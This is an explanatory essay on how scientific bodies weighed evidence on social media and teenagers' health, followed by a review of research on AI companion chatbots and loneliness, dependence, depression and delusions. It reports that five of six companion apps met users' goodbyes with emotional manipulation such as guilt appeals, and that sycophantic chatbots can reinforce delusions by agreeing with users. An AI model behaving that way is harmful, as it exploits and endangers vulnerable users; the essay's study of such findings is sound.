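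8. Be mindful of unintended harms. The association did not intend its 2015 resolution to explain mass shootings, but people used it that way, and its president later said that blaming games diverted attention from better predictors of violence.
9. Prioritise and encourage open science practices, such as registering a study's plan before collecting data and sharing the data afterwards. Ferguson's team struggled to reproduce the task force's meta-analysis five years later. Had the task force published a complete list of its studies, with the figures taken from each and the reasons for every exclusion, the two sides could at least have argued about the same numbers.

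## Social media warnings and the dispute over their evidence

Three American bodies published documents on social media and teenagers' health in 2023. The American Psychological Association published first, in May, and concluded that social media is neither good nor bad in itself. Two weeks later, Vivek Murthy, the Surgeon General under President Biden, concluded that nobody had shown it to be safe. In December, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private institution that advises the government, concluded that nobody had shown it to change the health of teenagers as a population. These conclusions are compatible, but Techdirt complained in *A Deeper Look At The Surgeon General's Report* that nearly all the coverage made Murthy's advisory sound like the opposite of the association's, when it read more like a less detailed version of it.

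### Three questions about one technology

The American Psychological Association's *Health Advisory on Social Media Use in Adolescence* (2023), written by a panel of 13, made ten recommendations, most of them about a particular feature, habit or kind of content. It advised adults to monitor most children's use between the ages of about 10 and 14, asked platforms not to steer users towards content that encourages self-harm, and told teenagers to limit comparisons of their looks with other people's. The advisory was more candid about its evidence than the association's 2005 resolution on violent games. It acknowledged that findings of causation were rare, that long-term studies were often unavailable, and that researchers had done little work with minority groups. But it did not explain how the panel had found its studies, and it gave no effect sizes, so a parent could learn that comparing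 looks online was associated with poorer body image but not how strongly.

In *Social Media and Youth Mental Health* (2023), U.S. Surgeon General Murthy concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to call social media "sufficiently safe" for children. He acknowledged that it helps some young people but warned of a "profound risk of harm". His office searched for English-language articles and took suggestions from experts, but did not attempt an exhaustive review.

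Unlike the psychologists, Murthy gave numbers. In a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had double the risk of poor mental health, even after researchers adjusted for their earlier mental health. As Facebook spread from one American college to the next, depression among students rose by 9% and anxiety by 12%. These are relative increases, so if 25 in 100 students were depressed before, about 27 would be depressed afterwards. Murthy reasoned that younger children, whose brains are at a more vulnerable stage, might fare worse. That is a guess, because the college students were older and used an early version of Facebook, before most people had smartphones.

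Six foundations gave the National Academies the broader task of weighing the risks and benefits of social media, recommending a strategy and setting out a research agenda. Its committee met six times in 2023, heard from 11 teenagers, and read mainly research published since 2018. The committee's report, *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024), said that meta-analyses had generally found small effects and weak associations, mostly from studies that measured people only once. It concluded that the literature did not show that social media causes changes in adolescent health at the population level. It also concluded that broad restrictions on young people's access were "neither practical nor desirable".

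| Document | Question | Method | Main conclusion | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Psychological Association, May 2023 | How should adolescents use social media? | Panel of 13 experts; no search method given | Effects depend on the child, the content and the platform's features | On neither side; precautions against specific risks |
| U.S. Surgeon General, May 2023 | Is social media safe enough for children and adolescents? | Electronic searches and experts' suggestions; not exhaustive | Benefits for some, serious risks for others, safety not established | Platforms must be shown to be safe |
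| National Academies, December 2023 | What are the risks and benefits, and what should be done? | Committee review, mainly of research from 2018 to 2023; not systematic | No demonstrated effect on health at the population level | Mostly on those who want broad restrictions |

The National Academies committee wrote that restrictions would be justified to protect the most vulnerable if young people's overall experience of social media were anywhere from harmful to neutral. Missing proof of harm was therefore not enough for the committee to oppose restrictions. Its objection depends heavily on the benefits of social media, such as support for gay and transgender teenagers, or for those coping with illness or bereavement. The evidence for benefits was not obviously stronger than the evidence for harm. One meta-analysis of more than 200 papers, cited by the committee, found small associations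 between social media use and anxiety and depression, and a small association with feeling socially connected.

A good argument for Murthy's standard is that companies hold the data independent researchers need, so if critics have to prove harm, a company can protect itself by keeping its data private. But Murthy left "sufficiently safe" undefined, and no company could show that a product used by nearly every teenager is safe for each of them. A standard that nobody can meet gives companies little reason to try, and it doesn't help a parent decide whether a 14-year-old should have an account.

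Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) compared the three bodies' documents in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*. They found that the documents drew on broadly similar types of research, but that less than 1% of their sources overlapped. The bodies also differed in how accurately they cited studies, how much context they gave, how openly they acknowledged limitations and how strongly they worded their conclusions. The comparison appeared as a chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026), whose theme was social media.

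One of the few shared sources was a British study which found that social media use predicted lower life satisfaction at certain ages, around 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. Murthy cited it as a reason for extra scrutiny of social media during adolescence. The psychologists cited it to support their view that risks are probably greater in early adolescence than later. The National Academies committee used it to criticise researchers who treat all adolescents as one group. Each use is defensible, but people who read only one of the documents would get different ideas of the study's purpose depending on which one they read.

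None of the three bodies carried out a systematic review, so none had a stated rule for which studies to include. Such a rule would have let outsiders see whether the bodies disagreed about the evidence or had merely selected different parts of it, though it would not have settled the argument. Andrew Przybylski, an Oxford psychologist who rated these documents, is also a party to the scientific dispute. The overlap figure is easy to check, but his ratings of how well each body worded its conclusions involve more judgement.

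### Double the risk, or a correlation of 0.08

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, is the best-known advocate of the view that social media causes serious harm. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) ask whether the platforms are reasonably safe for children, a question close to Murthy's, and answer no. They also ask whether the platforms have harmed whole populations, a question on which the National Academies found the evidence lacking, and conclude that they "very likely" have.

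Some of the safety evidence against social media does not depend on statistics about depression. *The Case Against Social Media* (2026), a chapter summary published by After Babel, cites internal Instagram research in which 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported an unwanted sexual advance in the previous week. Nobody needs a longitudinal study to know that this is bad for a child. But outsiders can't always check company research. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked documents that included a finding that Instagram worsened body image for one in three teenage girls. The National Academies cautioned that nobody could verify the methods behind those documents.

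The academic dispute is mainly about anxiety and depression. Haidt and Rausch point to a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds. Depression was about twice as common among those who used social media for at least five hours a day as among those who used it for less than an hour. Among girls, the risk was 2.65 times as high.

Researchers who see little effect usually cite correlations across all users. In 2019 Przybylski and Amy Orben analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. A 2024 meta-analysis in *JAMA Pediatrics* pooled 143 studies of more than a million adolescents and found a correlation of 0.08 between time on social media and symptoms of anxiety and depression. Omary and Singer cite this meta-analysis in *The Surgeon General’s Screen Warning Is Not Science* (2026) as evidence that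 the associations are small and inconsistent.

Both sets of figures can be right. Suppose that 15 in every 100 teenagers are heavy users, and that 20% of them are depressed, compared with 10% of everyone else. Heavy users then have double the risk, but the correlation between heavy use and depression is only 0.11. If heavy use caused the whole difference, it would account for about one case of depression in eight. That would be a serious public health problem, though most cases would have other causes. Haidt and Rausch also argue that critics often dilute the association by "blending", such as by averaging email with social media, or adults with teenage girls. This criticism applies to the 2019 study, which covered digital technology in general. But researchers can also exaggerate an effect if they choose the worst-affected group after looking at the data, so studies that name the group in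 advance are more convincing.

The two sides also disagree about whether social media use or poor mental health comes first. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reads the research as showing that children who are already struggling tend to spend more time online. She gave this view in a *New York Times* article that The Star republished as *A vacant surgeon general's office issues a warning about screen time* (2026). Haidt and Rausch cite longitudinal studies in reply. In a large American study of child development, increases in social media use predicted later increases in depression, while another analysis of the same children found that earlier anxiety and depression did not predict later use. They acknowledge that other studies have found effects in both directions.

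The National Academies committee judged that longitudinal studies had mostly found small effects or none. It added that such studies can miss a third factor, as when a teenager who learns that her parents are divorcing turns to social media at once and becomes depressed months later. Omary and Singer make a related argument, citing studies in which the association disappears once researchers adjust for neuroticism, poor control of emotions and weak social support. This is less decisive than they suggest, because if social media itself weakens friendships or makes emotions harder to manage, adjusting for those things removes part of the effect that researchers want to measure.

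Randomised trials avoid many of these problems. Haidt and Rausch cite a 2025 meta-analysis of 32 experiments in which people cut down on social media and reported fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression. Most lasted only a week or two and mainly involved young adults. Participants also knew whether they had cut down, and those who had heard that social media is bad for them may have expected to feel better without it.

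Natural experiments compare places that gained a technology at different times. Haidt and Rausch report that young people's mental health worsened, especially among girls and young women, as high-speed internet spread in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States. These studies cover real populations over years, but fast internet brought games, streaming and pornography as well as social media. The Happier Lives Institute (2026), a research group that compares ways of improving well-being, notes that most of the evidence in the *World Happiness Report* is correlational or about internet use in general.

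Even if researchers agreed on the size of the effect, they would still argue about its importance, as they did with violent games. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026) describes the institute's view of an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, which many scholars would consider trivial. That would move a typical teenager from the 50th to about the 46th percentile of well-being. The institute argues that the harm could still be substantial across the millions or billions of young people who use social media.

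Current evidence that social media harms some heavy users is much stronger than the evidence that it is the main reason young people's wellbeing has declined in some countries. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026) finds that under-25s' ratings of their own lives have fallen by almost one point on a ten-point scale over the past decade in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, while the average for young people elsewhere has risen. The centre concludes that heavy social media use appears to be contributing to the fall in English-speaking countries and Western Europe. But the Happier Lives Institute notes that heavier use in the United States seems to explain only a small part of the difference between Americans and Britons.

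### What trials of individuals can miss

A trial usually assumes that treating one participant does not affect the others. Social media breaks this assumption, because what a teenager gets from a platform depends on who else is there. If one girl in a class deletes Instagram, she may sleep better but miss the conversation in which her friends arrange to meet. The two effects could cancel out, so a trial would record no benefit. If the whole class left, her friends would arrange to meet some other way, and she might sleep better without being left out. Haidt and Rausch use this reasoning to argue that trials understate the benefits of a school or district giving up social media together.

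Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) make the point more generally in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*. Observational studies often find worrying associations, while randomised trials tend to find small, conflicting or null effects. Literature reviews usually give more weight to the trials and often conclude that the concerns are overstated. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that trials also rely on assumptions that social media can easily violate, especially when the question is about society as a whole. They recommend combining both kinds of evidence, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do when they can't run an experiment on the whole system. Orben, who with Przybylski found such small associations in 2019, is a co-author, so this concern is not confined to Haidt's side.

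The argument weakens null results, but it does not show that a collective harm exists. The effect that trials miss could also be a benefit. An isolated gay teenager may depend on an online group that exists only because thousands of others use the same platform, and a trial that asks a few people to leave for two weeks will not measure what happens if the group disappears.

The National Academies committee was right that the literature had not established an effect of social media on the whole population. But most of the studies compared individuals with one another, and would have had difficulty detecting a change that affected nearly everyone. The committee noted that it is hard to study an exposure when almost everyone is exposed. The conclusion in its report is therefore only weak evidence that social media has had no such effect, though opponents of restrictions can easily present it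 as stronger evidence.

### From an advisory to a warning label

Lawmakers were already acting when the advisories appeared. Haugen's leak in 2021 had turned many of them against the industry. California passed a law in 2022 on companies' use of children's data, and Utah's governor signed limits on minors' use of social media in March 2023, two months before the advisories. President Biden had called for such legislation in his State of the Union address that year. The Washington Times (2023) reported that members of Congress had worked with the American Psychological Association while drafting bills against technology companies, so the association was helping to shape legislation before it published its health advice.

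The industry also used the psychologists' advisory. NetChoice (2023), a trade group for internet companies, published a page of "key quotes" that began with the sentence about social media not being inherently harmful. It also quoted the panel's statement that young people with symptoms of mental illness may benefit from social media. NetChoice left out the next sentence, in which the panel warned that the same young people may also be at higher risk from social media's negative aspects. The panel had put the benefit and the risk in separate sentences, which made it easy to quote one without the other.

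Both sides could also find support in the National Academies report. The Los Angeles Times headline *Science doesn’t yet support broad restrictions on teens’ access to social media* (2023) fairly summarized part of it. Linda Charmaraman, who had sat on the psychologists' panel, told the newspaper that sweeping limits should wait for more conclusive evidence. But the report's chair, Sandro Galea, and its editor, Gillian Buckley, saw good reason to act at once against specific harms, according to Medical Xpress (2024). The report's recommendations included better ways to deal with online harassment and abuse.

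Murthy had more influence when he called in June 2024 for a Surgeon General's warning label on social media platforms. Only legislators could require the label, and that September 42 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress to do so. Minnesota passed a label law in 2025, effective July 2026, and California and New York followed later that year. California's label, due to start in January 2027, attributes its message to the Surgeon General and tells young users that social media has not been proven safe for them. That warning is based on Murthy's 2023 statement that there was not enough evidence to judge whether social media was safe.

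The wording of California's label is the clearest sign of the advisory's influence, because it names its source. The states might have required some kind of health notice anyway. Colorado's governor signed such a law in early June 2024, days before Murthy made his proposal. It required platforms to show notices about the effects of social media to users under 18 who had spent an hour on a platform or were using it late at night. Murthy's proposal probably still gave the later laws their form and some of their authority.

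Colorado's law also shows how the scientific dispute can become a legal one. NetChoice sued, and in November 2025 a federal judge blocked the notices because they probably violated the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel companies to speak as well as to silence them. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has applied a more lenient test when a government requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. In 2024 a federal appeals court refused to apply that test to health warnings that Texas wanted on pornography websites, because the claims in them were too contested.

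Social media labels invite the same objection. A state can accurately say that the Surgeon General issued a warning. It will find it harder to defend a label implying that social media causes depression when the National Academies says the literature does not establish an effect on the population. An association that supports a label should therefore expect opposing lawyers to quote its own admissions of uncertainty. This is a reason to ask for a label that claims no more than the advisory does, not to leave those admissions out.

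Lawsuits against companies for their own conduct have gone further. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a young woman, and a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about safety. The evidence included internal company documents and academic research. The Los Angeles verdict concerned harm to one person, so it does not establish how much of the national rise in depression the companies' products explain.

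### The 2026 warning about screens

In May 2026 the U.S. federal government issued a much broader warning. *Surgeon General's Warning on the Harms of Screen Use* (2026) covers televisions, tablets, phones, games, social media, online gambling and chatbots, for everyone from birth to 18. When the warning appeared, the post of Surgeon General had been empty since January 2025, and the Trump administration had withdrawn two nominees, according to The Star.

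Staff in the Surgeon General's office and the health department wrote the advisory. They included Stefanie Spear, a close adviser to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and Stephanie Haridopolos, a family doctor in the Surgeon General's office. Three of the five officials listed under "Leadership" are physicians. The others are Spear, who directs the department's communications, and Kennedy's senior counsellor for policy. In his opening letter, Kennedy thanked a wide range of psychologists, paediatricians and researchers without naming them. The psychologists' association had named all 13 members of its panel in 2023, so readers could look up their previous work and opinions.

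The method was almost the same as Murthy's, and the advisory describes it in nearly the same words. It also states that the findings do not come from a formal systematic review and that the department used a version of ChatGPT to edit the text. The Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion's *Surgeon General's Warning on the Harms of Screen Use* (2026), a government catalogue entry, lists it under "HHS Non-systematic Review". Omary and Singer, who write for the libertarian Cato Institute, treat the lack of a systematic review as a serious defect, but all three 2023 documents lacked one too. The larger problem in 2026 was that the advisory applied the same quick method to a far wider subject, from infants' language to teenagers' posture.

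The advisory acknowledges that most studies are observational and that researchers have found "positive, negative, mixed, or no effects", but concludes that there is enough evidence of potential harm to act. John Torous, a psychiatrist who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, told the *New York Times* that the advisory "comes across as a little too certain".

The advisory is worded most confidently in its headings. One heading states that early exposure to screens "carries developmental and cognitive risks", but the text below it says that all the findings depend on the quality of the content, the caregiver's involvement and the context. When NTD News reported the advisory on social media, it quoted the heading and the sentence about poorer language but left out the qualification. Authors should expect news coverage to omit caveats that they put in the body text.

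The advisory also suggests time limits: no screens before 18 months, less than an hour a day under age 6, and two hours a day from ages 6 to 18. It cites the American Academy of Pediatrics' 2026 statement alongside these limits, although the Academy had dropped its universal two-hour limit for older children ten years earlier and now warns against relying on limits alone. *USA Today* and NBC's *Today* reported that the advisory suggested limits, while *Good Morning America* said it stopped short of specific ones.

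Kennedy defended acting on incomplete evidence by citing the precautionary principle, which he summarised as the rule that action cannot wait for all the evidence. Omary and Singer object that evidence is never complete, so the principle could justify any intervention. This is a good objection to the principle as Kennedy stated it, but it doesn't rule out every precaution. Phone-free family meals are a very small burden and need little evidence. But the advisory also calls for companies to eliminate recommendation algorithms and display a warning "before each use", which would affect millions of people who have no problem with screens.

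Supporters mostly welcomed the subject and the practical advice. A week after publication, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) compiled praise from Iowa's governor, members of Congress, doctors and campaigners. The school superintendents' association was among the more specific, endorsing the advice on phones and paper-based lessons, the exceptions for pupils who need devices, and the inclusion of parents. The president of the Child Mind Institute said that children should not have phones in school. Few of the quoted supporters discussed the quality of the research. The list also included Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine organisation that Kennedy used to chair, and its approval is unlikely to reassure the doctors who most distrust him.

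Researchers were less impressed. Odgers said that the advisory might be more of a winning political talking point than a meaningful change in policy, since few people object to telling children to play in parks. Jacqueline Nesi, a psychologist who had served on the 2023 panel, titled her review *We don't need another warning about screens* (Nesi, 2026). Other researchers pointed out that families had heard similar advice for years and children's screen time had remained high.

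Chatbots were one of the newer parts of the warning and had the least evidence behind them. The advisory states that companion AI "introduces new risks related to mental and physical well-being", citing only *Millions Turn to AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a three-page *JAMA* article by Rita Rubin. Elsewhere the advisory lists chatbots among the "emerging concerns" that policymakers should investigate, which better describes the state of knowledge. But it also counts chatbots as part of the "digital ecosystem" of screens, so its general advice applies to them too. A teenager would see the same warning about harmful screen use whether she opened a chatbot to check her algebra or to talk to a simulated boyfriend.

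## What is known about the harms and benefits of AI companions

The federal screen warning cited one three-page article on companion chatbots, but a panel that searched in late 2026 would find far more. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 3,137 articles and kept 119, all concerned with harm. Most of the 119 cannot show how chatbots affect people. Thirty-two contain no new data. Of the 29 on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested a chatbot's replies to invented or standardised queries without measuring anyone's health. Of the 36 on dependence, 19 measured correlations at a single point in time and only one was an experiment. The best evidence on companions comes from a handful of trials and two year-long surveys, and its quality varies considerably by outcome.

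### Rating certainty with GRADE

Panels that write clinical guidelines often rate evidence with a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They rate each outcome separately, because a trial can provide good evidence about mood but no useful evidence about suicide. The rating, which is high, moderate, low or very low, reflects how confident the panel is that the estimated effect is close to the true one. It does not measure how large or serious the effect is, and the panel decides separately how firmly to recommend something.

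Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts at low. The panel then looks for five faults, which *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* lists:

- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- inconsistency, when studies disagree
- indirectness, when the people, products or measures differ from the ones the panel cares about
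- imprecision, usually because too few people took part
- publication bias, when unfavourable results stay in a drawer

A panel can lower the rating by one level for each fault, or by two if the fault is very serious. It can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when an effect is very large.

*Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* covers 11 randomised trials. None was at high risk of bias, so the reviewers initially rated the evidence for an effect on depression as high quality. They lowered the rating to very low because results varied widely between trials, the pooled estimate was imprecise, and they suspected publication bias.

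### Loneliness

A conversation with a chatbot usually makes people feel less lonely for a while. De Freitas and colleagues tested this in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). In one experiment, adults spent 15 minutes doing nothing, watching YouTube, or talking to a companion chatbot, a chatbot posing as a person, or a real person. Loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale after the companion chatbot (an effect size of 0.25) and by about the same after the real person (0.24). It did not change significantly after YouTube, and it rose among those who did nothing. The researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits, mostly because of one confusing question, which left only 54 people in the companion chatbot group. The results held with those people included.

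In a second experiment, people chatted with a similar bot for 15 minutes a day for a week. They felt less lonely after each session than before it, with an average effect size of 0.20. But loneliness fell at least as fast over the week in a comparison group that only answered the daily questions, so the experiment did not show that the relief built up from day to day.

Longer trials that gave the comparison group something to do have found no lasting benefit. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a two-week trial of 296 first-semester students. Each day, one group messaged "Sam", a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, another texted a fellow student they did not know, and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end. Messaging Sam relieved bad moods better than journaling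 did, and Sam's messages expressed more empathy than those of the human partners. The researchers suspect that people also need to give support, which a chatbot does not need. They caution that the trial does not show harm, and that the result may not apply to an isolated 80-year-old, because students have many chances to meet people.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 adults to use Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, but with about 90 people in each group, they could easily have missed an effect as small as those debated for social media. People who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported that it had affected their social lives more. The researchers consider this a possible cause for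 concern, though their measure counted helpful and harmful effects alike.

The best-known trial is harder to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 adults were asked to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or holidays could explain both changes.

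Fang and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The regression coefficients were 0.03 for loneliness, 0.10 for dependence and −0.05 for socialising. The trial was randomised, but participants chose how long to talk, so a panel should grade this finding as observational evidence. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose month went badly may have both felt lonelier and talked more. The panel should also note that the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, which would be modest for someone in a relationship with a chatbot.

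Even the comparison between voice and text is hard to interpret. The researchers found less loneliness and dependence with voice than with text after adjusting for time spent. But voice made people talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, 4.4 with text), and adjusting for a variable that the treatment changed can undo the benefit of random assignment. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, so novelty may also have affected the results.

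Two studies have followed people for a year. In one of them, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they later felt lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not predict how connected people later felt, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. The link between chatbot use and later loneliness is fragile because it depends on the questionnaire used, and Folk and Dunn called their analysis exploratory. Folk cautioned 404 Media against calling the pattern a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could make them both lonelier and more inclined to use chatbots.

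*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. How intensively people used the chatbots at the start did not directly predict their later well-being. However, heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and heavy users at the second survey had lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person. By this indirect route, a user whose initial intensity was one standard deviation above average would end up 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being, which would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 49th percentile.

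Zhang and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with chatbots displacing human company. But they measured time with other people only at the second survey, when they also measured well-being. Someone who became depressed, stopped seeing friends and then turned to Character.AI would look the same in their data. Nearly 63% of the sample had dropped out by then, many because they had left the website where they were recruited, and more intensive users were less likely to return.

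One-off surveys have linked heavier companion use to both better and worse outcomes. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes an earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users by some of the same researchers. Intensive users with small social networks had lower well-being, but across the whole sample more intensive users seemed to do slightly better. Despite the headline, a single survey cannot show that companions worsened anyone's loneliness. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older adults in Guangzhou who used chatbots for company were less lonely than those who did not, especially if they had little human contact. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study that found a similar pattern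 for well-being. These results cannot show cause either, but they are a reason not to assume that the loneliest users fare worst everywhere.

### Emotional dependence

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for emotional needs in a way that is hard to reduce and interferes with the rest of life. Few studies measure all of this. Diel and colleagues point out that some questionnaires adapt older scales for smartphone or internet addiction, while others measure strong attachment but not signs of dependence. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, has a similar criticism of terms such as attachment, reliance and problematic use, and rates 16 of 22 empirical studies as weaker evidence.

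Estimates of dependence vary. In one survey that Diel and colleagues cite, 76% of 1,000 users had light to moderate dependence. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants averaged only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after their first week. The two groups differed, but a questionnaire that classes three in four users as dependent probably also measures ordinary habit or affection.

The strongest experiment comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tried to change how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship without affecting its other abilities. They trained a "steering vector" for Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download. The vector is a pattern that they could add to or subtract from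 the model's internal activity as it wrote. Adding it made the replies warmer, more personal and more humanlike, and subtracting it made them colder and more formal. They used it to create five versions of the chatbot, on a scale from −1 to +1, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

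People found the warmer versions more engaging at first, but this advantage shrank over the month from 11 points to 4 on a 100-point scale. Attachment did not fade in the same way. People with the warmer versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people with the colder versions, and at the end of the month they were 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. Both effects were strongest at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest version put some people off.

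Kirk and colleagues looked for participants who wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists associate with addiction, and found it in 23% of them. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed the pattern. When the warm version also discussed emotional topics, the figure was one in 11. An advisory could easily misuse these numbers, because the researchers diagnosed nobody with a dependence, and the rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. The trial is good evidence that a warm design increases attachment, but it would take longer to find out whether that attachment goes on to interfere with people's lives.

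Other results suggest that most people do not become dependent on AI companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. About a quarter of the people Zhang and colleagues reached again had stopped using Character.AI. Neither finding rules out a dependent minority, and some products seem designed to make users dependent. The same paper describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps responded to a user's goodbye with emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt. These tactics significantly increased engagement.

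### Depression and anxiety

Kirk and colleagues also provide the most precise estimate of how ordinary adults' mental health changes. They combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and well-being into one emotional health score. After four weeks, scores did not differ between people who used warm and cold versions of the chatbot (confidence interval for the difference −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). A large average effect of warmth over one month is therefore unlikely. But both groups used a chatbot, so the comparison cannot show how either would have fared without one.

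The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed their feelings with the chatbot ended the month 0.06 standard deviations worse off than people who discussed politics. Compared with people who had only one conversation, those who discussed politics were better off and those who discussed their feelings were no worse off. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to a month of conversations or a single one, so this comparison is weaker than the others. They suggest that emotional conversations may take up time that people could spend better.

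Chatbots designed to treat patients have better results. The best known is Therabot. *The Digital Mirror* summarises a 2025 trial in which Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 people with depression, anxiety or eating problems to a month of treatment with Therabot or to a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group.

The review *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* pools 27 trials with 4,247 participants. The chatbots use cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to recognise and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. On average, they reduced depressive symptoms by 0.55 standard deviations, which would leave a typical user better off than about 71% of the comparison group. But the reviewers rated their certainty as low because of a high risk of bias, varied results and imprecision. They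 calculated that a new trial could plausibly find anything from a very large benefit (1.23 standard deviations) to a slight harm (0.13).

Other reviews have found smaller effects. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies and found an effect of 0.40 on depression and no significant effect on anxiety. An earlier review of 18 trials, summarised in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, found effects of 0.26 on depression and 0.19 on anxiety. Five of those trials compared chatbot users with people on a waiting list. People waiting for treatment may put off other attempts to get better, which would make the chatbots look more effective than they are.

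A comparison with a general-purpose chatbot would be more useful to a panel. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. With about 60 people per group, the pilot can reliably detect only medium or large differences.

All of this is indirect evidence for an advisory on companions. Diel and colleagues note that studies of therapeutic chatbots typically include clinical oversight and safeguards, whereas many of the worst reported harms involve people using general-purpose chatbots alone. It would therefore be a mistake to treat Therabot's results as evidence that Character.AI is safe, or a death after months of talking to a companion as evidence against Therabot.

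### Children's social development

Every trial described so far recruited adults or university students. The most relevant study of younger people, by Huang and colleagues, surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. According to Diel and colleagues, those with more anxiety and depression at the first survey were more dependent on chatbots at the second, but earlier dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The desire to escape from problems seemed to explain part of the link. This is evidence against the idea that using chatbots makes healthy teenagers ill. Chatbots could still harm teenagers who were already struggling, because those who use one to avoid a problem may take longer to solve it.

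A survey of Danish high-school students found that those who used chatbots for social support were lonelier than those who used them only for practical tasks or not at all. Researchers who read forum posts about teenagers' overreliance on Character.AI found accounts of lost sleep, falling grades and repeated failed attempts to quit. People who post about such problems are not typical users, but their posts are a good guide to what surveys should cover.

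None of these studies measured social development. The worry is that a child who prefers a chatbot will get less practice with people who disagree, get bored or need something in return. Only one of the 32 conceptual articles in Diel and colleagues' review raised this worry. It is reasonable, although a shy child might also use a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation. To test it, researchers would have to follow children for several years and record how they make friends and settle quarrels, preferably by asking teachers and classmates as well as the children.

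### Delusions, self-harm and suicide

Trials cannot easily measure the most serious harms. Suicide, for example, is so rare that even a group of 3,534 people, the number in Kirk and colleagues' two studies combined, would probably have no suicides in a month. Most of the evidence on these harms therefore consists of what drug regulators call signals: case reports, clinical records, lawsuits and companies' own counts.

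Sycophantic chatbots may contribute to delusions by agreeing with users. A person mentions a suspicion, for example that strangers are sending coded messages, and the chatbot agrees and elaborates. The person becomes more confident and writes more, and the chatbot builds its next reply on what they have written. Kumari and Otermans (2026), in *Chatbot psychosis*, add that a chatbot that remembers personal details can seem to understand the user and share the belief. They consider it established that long, intense conversations can start or worsen delusions in some people, but acknowledge that there are no epidemiological studies and that the scale is unknown. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes more cautiously that reported cases can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

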